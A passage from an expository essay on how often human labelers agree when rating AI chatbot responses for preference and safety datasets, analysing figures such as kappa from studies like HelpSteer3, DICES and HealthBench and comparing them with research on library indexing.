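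Labelers' written reasons show that they at least think about length. Labelers for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, explained their choices in a few sentences. On science and mathematics prompts, 62.4 percent of the explanations contained a word connected with correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and 33.5 percent contained one connected with length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough". On coding prompts, the figures were 55.1 and 38.0 percent. These counts can't establish a bias, since detail is often a good reason to prefer a response and some labelers were surely complaining about long ones. Labelers who wrote "accurate" may also not have checked, and those who were swayed by length without noticing would have given some other reason.

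Eye tracking can pick up things that labelers don't write down. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes a labeler choosing the more helpful of two answers to a question about flavoring beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other discussed condiments and oddly remarked that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The labeler's gaze concentrated on that remark, and the labeler chose the response containing it. This is one example, and the gaze record can't prove that the remark caused the choice, but it is hard to see what made that response more helpful.

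Developers can make checking easier by giving labelers a reference answer. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which labelers with science or engineering degrees saw one beside the two responses. They were told to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. This should make labelers less likely to rely on those features as shortcuts, but it also gives them all the same source, so if a reference answer is wrong, careful labelers will all make the same mistake.

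### What agreement can and cannot rule out

Some developers use agreement to decide which labels to keep. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots know when to apply a user's remembered preferences, includes only items on which three labelers were unanimous. It excludes borderline cases, such as an unusual formatting style that some people find readable and others find out of place in formal writing. This filter is sensible if the labelers' mistakes are independent. When three such labelers are each right 84 percent of the time, their unanimous labels are right more than 99 percent of the time. But if all three just choose the longer response, the filter removes nothing, and the labels are as inaccurate as before.

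Even complete agreement can be uninformative. For *PairPref* (2026), another test of how chatbots use remembered preferences, two labelers judged whether the user's preference was still valid in each of 400 situations, and both answered yes every time. Raw and expected agreement were both 100 percent, so kappa was undefined because its formula became zero divided by zero. The preference may have been valid in all 400 situations, but labelers who never noticed an invalid one would have produced the same result. The same two labelers also agreed with each other but contradicted the original labels on 16 pairs of situations. Their agreement makes an error in the original labels more likely, but it can't prove one.

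For a two-way label, the limits can be stated exactly. Call a label right if it records what the developer wanted to measure, whether that is accuracy or the taste of a particular group of users. When two labelers disagree, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on a share $A$ of the items, their average accuracy must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{1-A}{2} \le \text{average accuracy} \le \frac{1+A}{2}$$

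At 73 percent agreement, average accuracy can't be higher than 86.5 percent, however good the instructions were. The same limit applies when one person labels the items twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who labeled the same items again three days later picked the same side only 68 percent of the time, so at most 84 percent of their labels could match any fixed standard. Even at 100 percent agreement, though, average accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

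To narrow that range, a developer needs evidence from outside the labels. The developer can take questions with known answers and write pairs of responses in which the accurate one is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. Labelers who judge accuracy will do about equally well on both kinds of pair, while labelers who always pick the longer response will agree perfectly with one another but be right only when the longer response is accurate.

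## Agreement in human preference datasets

Most preference data cannot be used to measure how often labelers agree. Xu and colleagues point out that major public datasets either have one label per comparison or merge several labels into one. The available agreement rates come from batches that several people labeled as a quality check, and from a few newer datasets that kept every label.

### OpenAI and Anthropic, 2020 to 2022

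For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI paid people to compare two summaries of the same text on a nine-point scale. Labelers went through paid training, and OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed enough with its researchers. Most comparisons had only one labeler, but 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool.

Labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. On the subset that researchers had labeled most, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The 77 percent figure excludes comparisons where either person was indifferent.

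Agreement depended heavily on which summaries the researchers compared. They agreed about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80 percent when a person had written one and a weaker model the other. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95 percent of the time, though people may defer to each other in discussion without being persuaded.

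OpenAI also found that a vote among three labelers matched the researchers' choice 77 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for a single labeler. That is close to the 78 percent expected if every comparison split labelers about 83 to 17. If labelers had instead been unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, voting would not have raised the match rate. So most of these comparisons probably had a majority view, assuming that the researchers judged much as another labeler would.

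*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, covers a much wider range of tasks. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, following detailed instructions. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for a second group from the same suppliers who had not taken the screening test. The test measured sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful outputs, and people chosen for those qualities may not agree more about which response is best.

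Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63 percent agreement between researchers and labelers. Anthropic largely let labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected them by the quality of their side of the conversation, without checking whether their preferences agreed with anyone else's. The finished dataset omits comparisons where the labeler expressed only the weakest preference.

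For a balanced two-way label, 63 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, and 72.6 percent to 0.45. OpenAI's written instructions may explain part of that difference. But the 63 percent is agreement between labelers and researchers, while the 72.6 percent is agreement among labelers, and the two companies' labelers judged different material.

### Datasets with several labels per comparison

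*HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, used 16 labelers chosen from 50 candidates. To qualify, a candidate had to get at least nine out of ten easy comparisons right. Four people labeled each comparison in the main set. Leave-one-out agreement, which compares each person with the others who labeled the same item, averaged 67.0 percent and ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across 11 types of task.

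Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual labels behind two larger datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two people's labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average expected if the labels were unrelated to the item. With disagreements left in, the results were 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

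*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, but NVIDIA, which built the dataset, calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. Labelers compared two responses on a six-step scale, from one being much better to the other being much better, with no option for a tie. NVIDIA kept the three labels that agreed most on each item, then discarded the item if those three were still more than two steps apart. It also discarded any item for which someone had marked neither response as valid.

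Random labels can look reliable after this filter. If five labelers ignore the responses and each pick one of the six steps at random, at least three must land on the same side of the scale. Labels on one side are never more than two steps apart, so the filter keeps every item. The average squared difference among the three closest labels is 1.04, against 9.07 for labels from different items, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1.04/9.07, or 0.885, almost exactly the published figure. With only three labels per item, random choices would still give a kappa of 0.83, although the filter would discard 72 percent of the items.

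Reward models trained on NVIDIA's labels did well on benchmarks, so the labelers were surely not choosing at random, but the kappa of 0.890 is not evidence of that.

| Dataset | Labelers | Scale | Labels per item | Agreement | Disagreement removed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HREF* | 16, screened | Choice between two responses | 4 | 67.0% | No sign of it |
| MultiPref | 189, recruited online | Significantly better, slightly better or tied | 4 | Weighted kappa 0.268 | No |
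| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000, in the US | Each response scored from 1 to 5 | 3–5 | Weighted kappa 0.389 | No |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Over 6,400, in 77 countries and regions | Six steps, no tie | 3–5 | Weighted kappa 0.890 | Yes |

### What divides labelers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues called a comparison "diverging" if labelers disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of comparisons diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24 percent did. They read samples of these comparisons and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The shares below add up to more than 100 percent because one comparison can have several causes. The last column matches each category to the nearest of the three causes of disagreement among indexers: the vocabulary, the indexer's expertise and the document itself.

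| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Nearest cause in indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% | The document |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% | None |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% | None |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% | None |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Expertise, in part |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | None |
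| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% | Expertise, in part |
| An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% | None |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% | Vocabulary, loosely |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Expertise |

MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals divided its labelers so much more often.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differing tastes, not labelers' mistakes. The table supports only part of that conclusion. Its last row covers errors in the chatbots' responses, which labelers can miss or weigh differently. It has no row for labelers who were tired or clicked the wrong button, and nobody could spot such labels by reading the two responses. The causes are also hard to identify. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 comparisons from each dataset, their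 kappa was just under 0.6. Almost any two responses differ in length, so it would help to know how often length differed as much when all the labelers agreed.

The researchers also tested whether reward models score two responses closer together when people disagree about which is better. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's merged scores, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when labelers agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most of them called a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging comparisons, about halfway between those two figures. It was 1.34 when labelers strongly preferred opposite responses, which is closer to the gap for an agreed winner.

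In a second test, the researchers checked whether reward models give closer scores to two responses when the comparison between them is strongly contested. They measured how often a randomly chosen contested comparison had a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one. For reward models that give each response a single score, including two leading ones, this happened 40 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. For models that predict a spread of scores, it happened 55 to 65 percent of the time. So the usual kind of reward model learns which response is more popular without learning how many people would object.

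### Taste and value

Vocabulary has only a loose counterpart in preference labeling, because labelers don't have to come up with words. Choosing between two refusals that differ in tone is a little like an indexer choosing between "planting date" and "sowing date", since people can agree on the substance and still choose differently. The word "helpful" in the instructions can cause a similar problem. One labeler may consistently take it to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive.

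The effects of expertise and of the item itself carry over more directly from indexing to preference labeling. A labeler who doesn't know the subject can miss an error, just as an indexer can miss a topic. Labelers disagree over a request that can be read two ways, much as indexers disagree over a report with several topics.

Differences of taste and value have no real counterpart in the indexing experiments, although the disagreement between the two indexers who gave the same report 2 and 17 terms is similar. Each had a defensible view of how many terms were enough. Their employer could have set a rule for the number of terms, and searchers might have benefited. A developer can likewise tell labelers to prefer the shorter response, which will probably raise agreement. But the labels will then reflect the developer's rule, so they won't show how much detail people like, if that was what the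 developer wanted to learn.

Hjørland's argument that a library should index for its own users is the closest parallel in the indexing literature to a conflict of values. But libraries with different users can keep different catalogs, whereas a single reward score has to serve everybody.

A preference for one response also doesn't mean that the other is unacceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge responses to 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt, marking each of its three responses as acceptable or not. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses won majority approval. The researchers illustrate this with the question of when Malaysia became independent, which can be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

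The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 65 percent of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more responses would have been accepted by a majority on about 80 percent of prompts. The study does show that people often find several responses acceptable, so a forced choice can produce disagreement between labelers who would have been content with either response.

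Preference data misses some disagreements about values because labelers can only choose among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and their choices varied widely within every country. The study also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. Sets of four responses sampled in the ordinary way included one reflecting traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average.

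Suppose a grieving user asks for comfort. Some people would prefer a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both responses are secular, the labelers may agree, but only because they had no faith-based response to choose. Similarly, indexers can't disagree about whether to assign a heading that their vocabulary lacks.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that asking one model for four responses representing diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60 percent. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 sets of responses, which is enough to tell a steady majority from an even split.

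### When labelers contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined labelers' self-consistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale, but more than 40 percent of the participants came from the US and UK, according to Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*. In PluriHarms, a safety dataset, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were.

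The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They measured similarity by the cosine between the prompts' embeddings, with a cutoff of 0.9 for PRISM. They lowered the cutoff to 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had scored the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7 percent) were.

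Differences between the paired prompts explain much of the PluriHarms figure. The 673 pairs of scores come from seven pairs of prompts, and a researcher judged only three of those to be equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was worse, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty to an animal. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, labelers scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. Those labelers were noticing a real difference, but these cases still count toward the 240. Leaving them out of the 240 lowers the rate to about 20 percent, the same as PRISM's.

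Even the "equivalent" prompts differed slightly. Two of them asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and labelers on average scored one 15 points higher than the other. One labeler gave them 100 and 0, which is hard to defend, but an average difference that large suggests labelers inferred different things from the two wordings.

In PRISM, the prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the responses were identical in only 65. In the other 71, the participant scored two different responses and may simply have liked one better. An appendix gives an inconsistency rate of 54.9 percent for PRISM at the same cutoff, based on 43,933 pairs instead of 683. The larger set may include many pairs in which one person scored different models' answers to the same prompt, which would make that rate mostly a measure of preference.

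The clearest evidence is 44 cases in which a participant gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One participant typed "Hello", got a friendly greeting and an offer of help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the participant probably had no real preference to report. In another 14, including one with a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, they thought the participant had formed a view on the spot. These are one team's interpretations, and a score may also have depended on what else was on the screen. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often labelers contradict themselves.

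When labelers saw the same items again after three days, they repeated only 68 percent of their choices. This is a better guide to how consistent individual labelers are, and it is lower than the agreement between different people in either OpenAI study. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that every split between labelers reflects a lasting difference in taste.

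### Which predictions hold

The best-supported prediction is that some disagreement comes from the item itself. In OpenAI's summarization work, agreement among researchers varied by about 15 points with the kind of comparison, and the kind that was hardest for researchers was also hardest for labelers. Agreement in *HREF* varied by a similar amount across task types.

Shared rules may raise agreement. Labelers with detailed instructions agreed more than Anthropic's did, but no one gave the same comparisons to people with and without instructions. Expertise did not clearly help. OpenAI's researchers knew the task and had drafted the instructions, yet they agreed with each other only about as often as the labelers did, though more often after they talked.

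None of these datasets tests whether better definitions or more distinct options would improve agreement, or whether the responses that divide non-experts also divide experts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* came closest to answering the second question by using specialists for science and programming. But the specialists and the general labelers worked on different prompts, and after filtering, their weighted kappas were all between 0.89 and 0.90.

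## Agreement in safety labeling

Safety labelers work more like indexers than preference labelers do, because they decide which categories from a written policy apply to a prompt or response, and they make some of the same mistakes. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, examined 91 cases in which most of the labelers disagreed with most of a panel of AI models reading the same policy. Labelers often marked a neighboring category, such as financial harm, but missed non-violent crime when both applied. Indexers make a similar mistake when they put one paper under two near-synonyms.

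A full safety label can record whether an item is harmful, the kind of harm, and its severity. Labelers may agree on one of these but not another.

### Harm, category and severity

For *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, two labelers judged the same 500 prompts. They agreed on whether a prompt was harmful 94.4 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.82. For 291 prompts that both had called harmful, they also decided whether to accept a category proposed in advance, with a kappa of 0.84. That is high for categories, but confirming a proposed category is easier than choosing one. The calculation also leaves out 99 harmful prompts whose proposed category was "Other", which may well be the hardest to classify.

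Agreement is lower when researchers choose hard prompts. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) drew its prompts from cases that a strong automatic filter had misclassified, and labelers scored them on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. On the 225 prompts with two or more labelers, kappa was 0.55 when the scores were reduced to a yes-or-no decision. Labelers who disagreed were usually only one point apart, but a one-point difference between the two middle scores becomes a full disagreement in a yes-or-no decision.

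*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) measured agreement on all three decisions among the same people. Four labelers with personal experience of disability and professional experience of AI testing or accessible design rated 175 prompts about disability. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for which disability a prompt concerned and 0.63 for how harmful it was on a five-point scale. It was between 0.43 and 0.56 for three questions about severity, on urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person.

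Two of the four labelers then marked each of 525 chatbot responses as harmful or safe. Kappa averaged only 0.31. Raw agreement was 73 percent, about the same as in OpenAI's preference data, but chance agreement was higher, at about 61 percent, because they marked only about a quarter of the responses harmful.

Hooper's measure can also be applied to these data by treating "harmful" as an index term. Both labelers assigned it to 67 responses and only one assigned it to another 143, so agreement was 67/210, or 32 percent. If a developer collected every response that either labeler called harmful, the labelers would have disagreed on about two-thirds of them.

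Some disagreement about severity comes from how people use a scale. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) distinguishes this from responsiveness, which is whether a labeler's scores rise as violations get worse. Kim and colleagues' four labelers had median harm scores ranging from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. So they differed more in strictness than in which kinds of harm they considered worse.

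### Concrete questions and abstract ones

Indexers agreed much more on check tags than on other headings, so safety labelers should agree more on concrete, closed questions than on abstract ones. Kim and colleagues' results mostly fit. Their labelers agreed most on the kind of disability, which is close to a question of fact. When labeling responses, they agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping, and least on pity (kappa 0.09) and erasure (kappa 0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters. Telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to find out whether an egg has cooked is plainly dangerous, but people disagree about where sympathy becomes pity. Stereotyping is not an especially concrete category, though, and the kappas for pity and erasure are each based on only about 30 responses.

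Berlin and Swanda's results are weaker support than they appear. Three people read the same detailed policy and judged what users intended in 392 conversations. They disagreed on 9 conversations for hate speech, 17 for harassment and 118 for non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda point out that hate speech has tight boundaries, while non-violent crime ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs.

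But the conversations came from a benchmark with no hate speech category, so probably few of them called for that label. If three labelers each marked a random 1 percent of conversations as hate speech, they would disagree on about 12 of the 392. The figure of 9 is therefore consistent with both excellent agreement and labelers who almost never chose the same conversations. A kappa for each category would help distinguish the two.

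### DICES and later datasets with many labelers

Most safety datasets have three to five labels per item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the more balanced of their two sets, 123 people in the United States each labeled the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of these people for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, leaving 104 labels per conversation. The other set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 labels each, from people in India and the United States.

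For each of the 350 conversations, labelers judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and other policy violations. As with check tags, they had to consider every question for every conversation. One "yes" made a person's overall label "unsafe". Of all the labels, just over 60 percent were safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure.

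*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.24 for this set. The rule for combining answers may be partly responsible, because labelers can agree on most of the closed questions and still often disagree on the overall label. Suppose two labelers each have an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question about a harmless conversation. They would give the same answer to 96 percent of the questions. But each would have a 28 percent chance of calling the conversation unsafe ($1 - 0.98^{16}$), and they would disagree on the overall label 40 percent of the time.

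Aroyo and colleagues balanced the labelers by age and by race or ethnicity so that researchers could look for differences between groups. Latine labelers agreed most with one another when measured by inter-rater reliability, but white labelers agreed most when measured by how many people chose the most popular answer. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* reports that demographic traits predicted individual labels only weakly.

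Demographic groups can still differ on particular kinds of reply. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trained simple rule-based models to predict each group's majority label, then compared the rules. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by ice, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature before changing the subject. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older labelers were more likely to accept it. College-educated labelers objected to a reply that suggested tea for a cough, but those with at most a high school education did not. With so many groups to compare on 350 conversations, some differences like these would appear by chance.

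Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended the approach to AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people in 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and collected 20 to 30 or more ratings for each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. A randomly chosen woman was only slightly more likely than not (55 percent) to give a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man. For Black and white raters the figure was 57 percent. Both gaps shrank when raters judged how harmful *other* people would find the image. Overall reliability was 0.24, but this is weak evidence about agreement on ordinary images because Rastogi and colleagues had favored images that divided trained raters.

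In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) also selected prompts for disagreement. They had a language model write versions of each request ranging from benign to plainly harmful, and kept 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred people in the United States then scored every prompt from 0 to 100. Scores varied most for prompts at intermediate to fairly high levels of harm.

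People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher scores, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Yet demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in scores, or 6.9 percent when interactions between traits were included. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved self-harm or harm to children, explained 27 percent. Balancing the groups in a labeling team can prevent one group's habits from dominating the data, but most disagreement will remain within the groups.

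Having many labelers does not guarantee a stable verdict either. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labelers from the PluriHarms data, the majority verdict reversed on 18.6 percent of the prompts. However, their test also counted people as inconsistent for scoring a worse prompt higher, so they may have removed some attentive labelers.

### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four chatbots. The chatbots were answering invented messages, of varying severity and directness, about conditions including depression, psychosis, addiction and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Psychiatrists might be expected to agree more than members of the public about whether such answers could harm someone with a mental illness.

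Rater A specialized in children and adolescents and had four years of clinical experience. Rater B treated adults and had 13 years. Rater C worked with all ages, had eight years of experience and took a cultural approach to psychiatry. They spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practicing together, then worked alone, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. They scored every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors.

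The main measure was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 are poor by a common guideline.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
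| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.147 |

These figures are very low for trained people with a shared rubric. On the two harm factors, they are partly due to a lack of variety in the answers. All three psychiatrists gave average scores of 4 or more, so most answers were near the top of the scale. When answers hardly differ, small differences between raters dominate the statistic, even if their scores are usually within a point of each other.

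Jafari and colleagues stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most on the most dangerous subjects. They measured disagreement by the mean distance of an answer's three scores from their average. This was 0.602 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is probably not due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 have a mean distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have a mean distance of 0.67, so the typical spread was moderate for every subject.

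The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient with answers that could not. Rater B worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and not seek help again. Rater C thought that advice suited to one cultural community could be completely wrong for another, and gave the lowest scores overall. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three applied coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores therefore produces a judgment none of them holds.

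Their best evidence is the factor for boundaries, which covers how clearly a chatbot explains its limits. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4. According to the interviews, Rater C reserved high scores for answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The negative alpha reflects this constant gap, not opposite reactions to particular answers. If one rater gave everything a 4 and another gave everything a 2, alpha would be close to −1.

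The raters seem to have disagreed about what AI should do, but the rubric was also unclear. To earn a 4, an answer needed a "clear role statement", which is close to Rater C's standard. A 2 was for an answer that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. The rubric gave no obvious score for an answer that had no disclaimer but did not overstep, and the raters may have interpreted it differently in that case. They would probably have agreed almost completely on a closed question, such as whether the answer states that it comes from an AI.

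Jafari and colleagues treat Rater C's high harm scores as a sign that Rater C saw the most harm, and cite this as evidence of a coherent outlook, but a 5 on the rubric's scale means no foreseeable harm. Either Rater C followed the rubric and found the answers nearly harmless but their disclaimers inadequate, or Rater C reversed the scale and part of the disagreement was a mistake. The interviews still make it likely that the psychiatrists had different priorities, but three people's explanations, given afterwards, can't show how much of the disagreement those priorities caused.

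### When expertise does not help

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbots' medical answers. The physicians decided whether a response met a given criterion. Nearly every case had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Since 77 percent of all judgments were "met", chance agreement is about 65 percent and kappa is roughly 0.36. The original HealthBench paper reports lower agreement, 55 to 75 percent, but that range probably refers to an F-measure averaged over the "met" and "not met" answers.

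Individual strictness mattered much less here than among the psychiatrists. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in judgments, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians hardly changed the rate of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians judging cases in their own specialty agreed more than others, but the test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged. Criteria with evaluative wording had more disagreement, as the check tags would suggest, but the wording and length of the criteria and responses together explained only about 1 percent of it.

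Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians split on 28.0 percent of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2 percent where nothing was uncertain and 13.4 percent where medicine had no settled answer. Doctors may agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a response should acknowledge it, but may each picture a different patient when a message omits age or medication. Even so, missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of it may be physicians' own inconsistency.

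None of these studies directly tests whether expertise raises agreement, because none had experts and non-experts independently label the same items. In DICES, which comes closest, a safety specialist labeled each of the 350 conversations and a group of five others checked the label. The resulting label differed from the crowd's majority on 34 percent of conversations, and in most of those the specialists chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe". Expertise clearly affected the labels, but we can't tell how often the specialists would have agreed independently, because they checked one another's labels.

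Older research on relevance judgments found that medical experts agreed more than librarians did. Expertise should likewise help when a labeler would otherwise miss a fact, such as that a dose is dangerous, but it can't supply facts that a user left out. Expertise can also make labelers disagree when it comes from different experiences. Each of Kim and colleagues' labelers gave the highest harm scores to the categories closest to their own disability. The psychiatrists shared a rubric but had different priorities, much like the indexers who assigned 2 and 17 terms to the same report.

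### One prompt, three sources of disagreement

PluriHarms participants disagreed over one prompt about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement about safety: labelers get the task wrong, the policy is unclear, or people differ about what is harmful. All three could contribute to the disagreement over this prompt.

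Suppose a developer's policy prohibits requests for instructions on self-harm, and labelers must mark each prompt harmful or harmless. One labeler notices the word "self-harm" in a prompt and clicks "harmful" without reading the rest. That is an error, and they might well choose differently if they read the prompt more carefully.

Two other labelers read the whole prompt but disagree about whether a list of objects amounts to instructions. The policy is unclear on this point, and adding a sentence could settle it.

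Now suppose the policy instead tells labelers to mark a prompt harmful if answering it would do more harm than good. A school nurse marks this one harmless because staff need to know what to look for. A colleague marks it harmful because a student in crisis might use the list. Both understand the prompt and the policy, but they disagree about which risk matters more. Li and colleagues gave participants no policy and told them to rely on their own values, so a split in their data could reflect carelessness, different values, or different ideas of what "harmful" means.

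Asking people to label the prompt again would expose some careless errors, but not a consistent misunderstanding. Oesterling and colleagues found such a misunderstanding in DICES by fitting simple rules to each person's labels and comparing them with rules fitted to the specialists' labels. Some labelers called conversations unsafe because of what the *user* had written, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a follow-up question about something harmful. The specialists considered those replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

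Such rules can show which replies a labeler objects to, but not why. Someone who marks a change of subject as unsafe may have misunderstood the policy, or may believe a chatbot should challenge a racist remark. Oesterling and colleagues accept that unclear policies and differences of value often overlap, because clarifying a policy means choosing between values. If the developer added a sentence prohibiting lists of objects used in self-harm, the nurse and the colleague would both mark the prompt as harmful, but the nurse would still think the rule was wrong.

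## What label disagreement does to the system that uses the labels

Index terms and preference labels serve a purpose, such as helping a search find the right documents or a chatbot give good answers. Disagreement among the people who supply them may be harmless if the system works about as well no matter whose terms or labels it uses. Search researchers had to consider this possibility early, because disagreement ended their first experiment.

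### A test that two teams could not score

In the early 1950s, two organizations indexed the same 15,000 documents. The Armed Services Technical Information Agency (ASTIA) used conventional subject headings, while a company called Documentation Inc. used "uniterms", single words that a searcher could combine. Each team searched its own index for answers to the same 98 requests, then judged which of the documents it found were relevant.

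According to Saracevic, who draws on a 1956 report by C. D. Gull, the teams' lists of relevant documents overlapped very little. Each team then reviewed the other's list and accepted some more documents, but they still agreed on only 30.9 percent. Without a shared list, nobody could say which index worked better, and the test went no further.

Gull's report did show why searches miss documents. Documentation Inc. found 492 documents that ASTIA accepted as relevant but had not selected. According to the National Bureau of Standards, ASTIA's searchers overlooked 98 of these while looking under the right heading, although the catalog cards gave enough information. They missed another 102 because the heading didn't occur to them or had too many cards under it. Only 21 of the misses came from inadequate headings on the documents.

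Saracevic thinks later researchers learned from this failure to let a single judge decide what was relevant to each request. This gave every test an undisputed answer key, but it left open whether a different judge would have produced a different winner.

### Changing the judges

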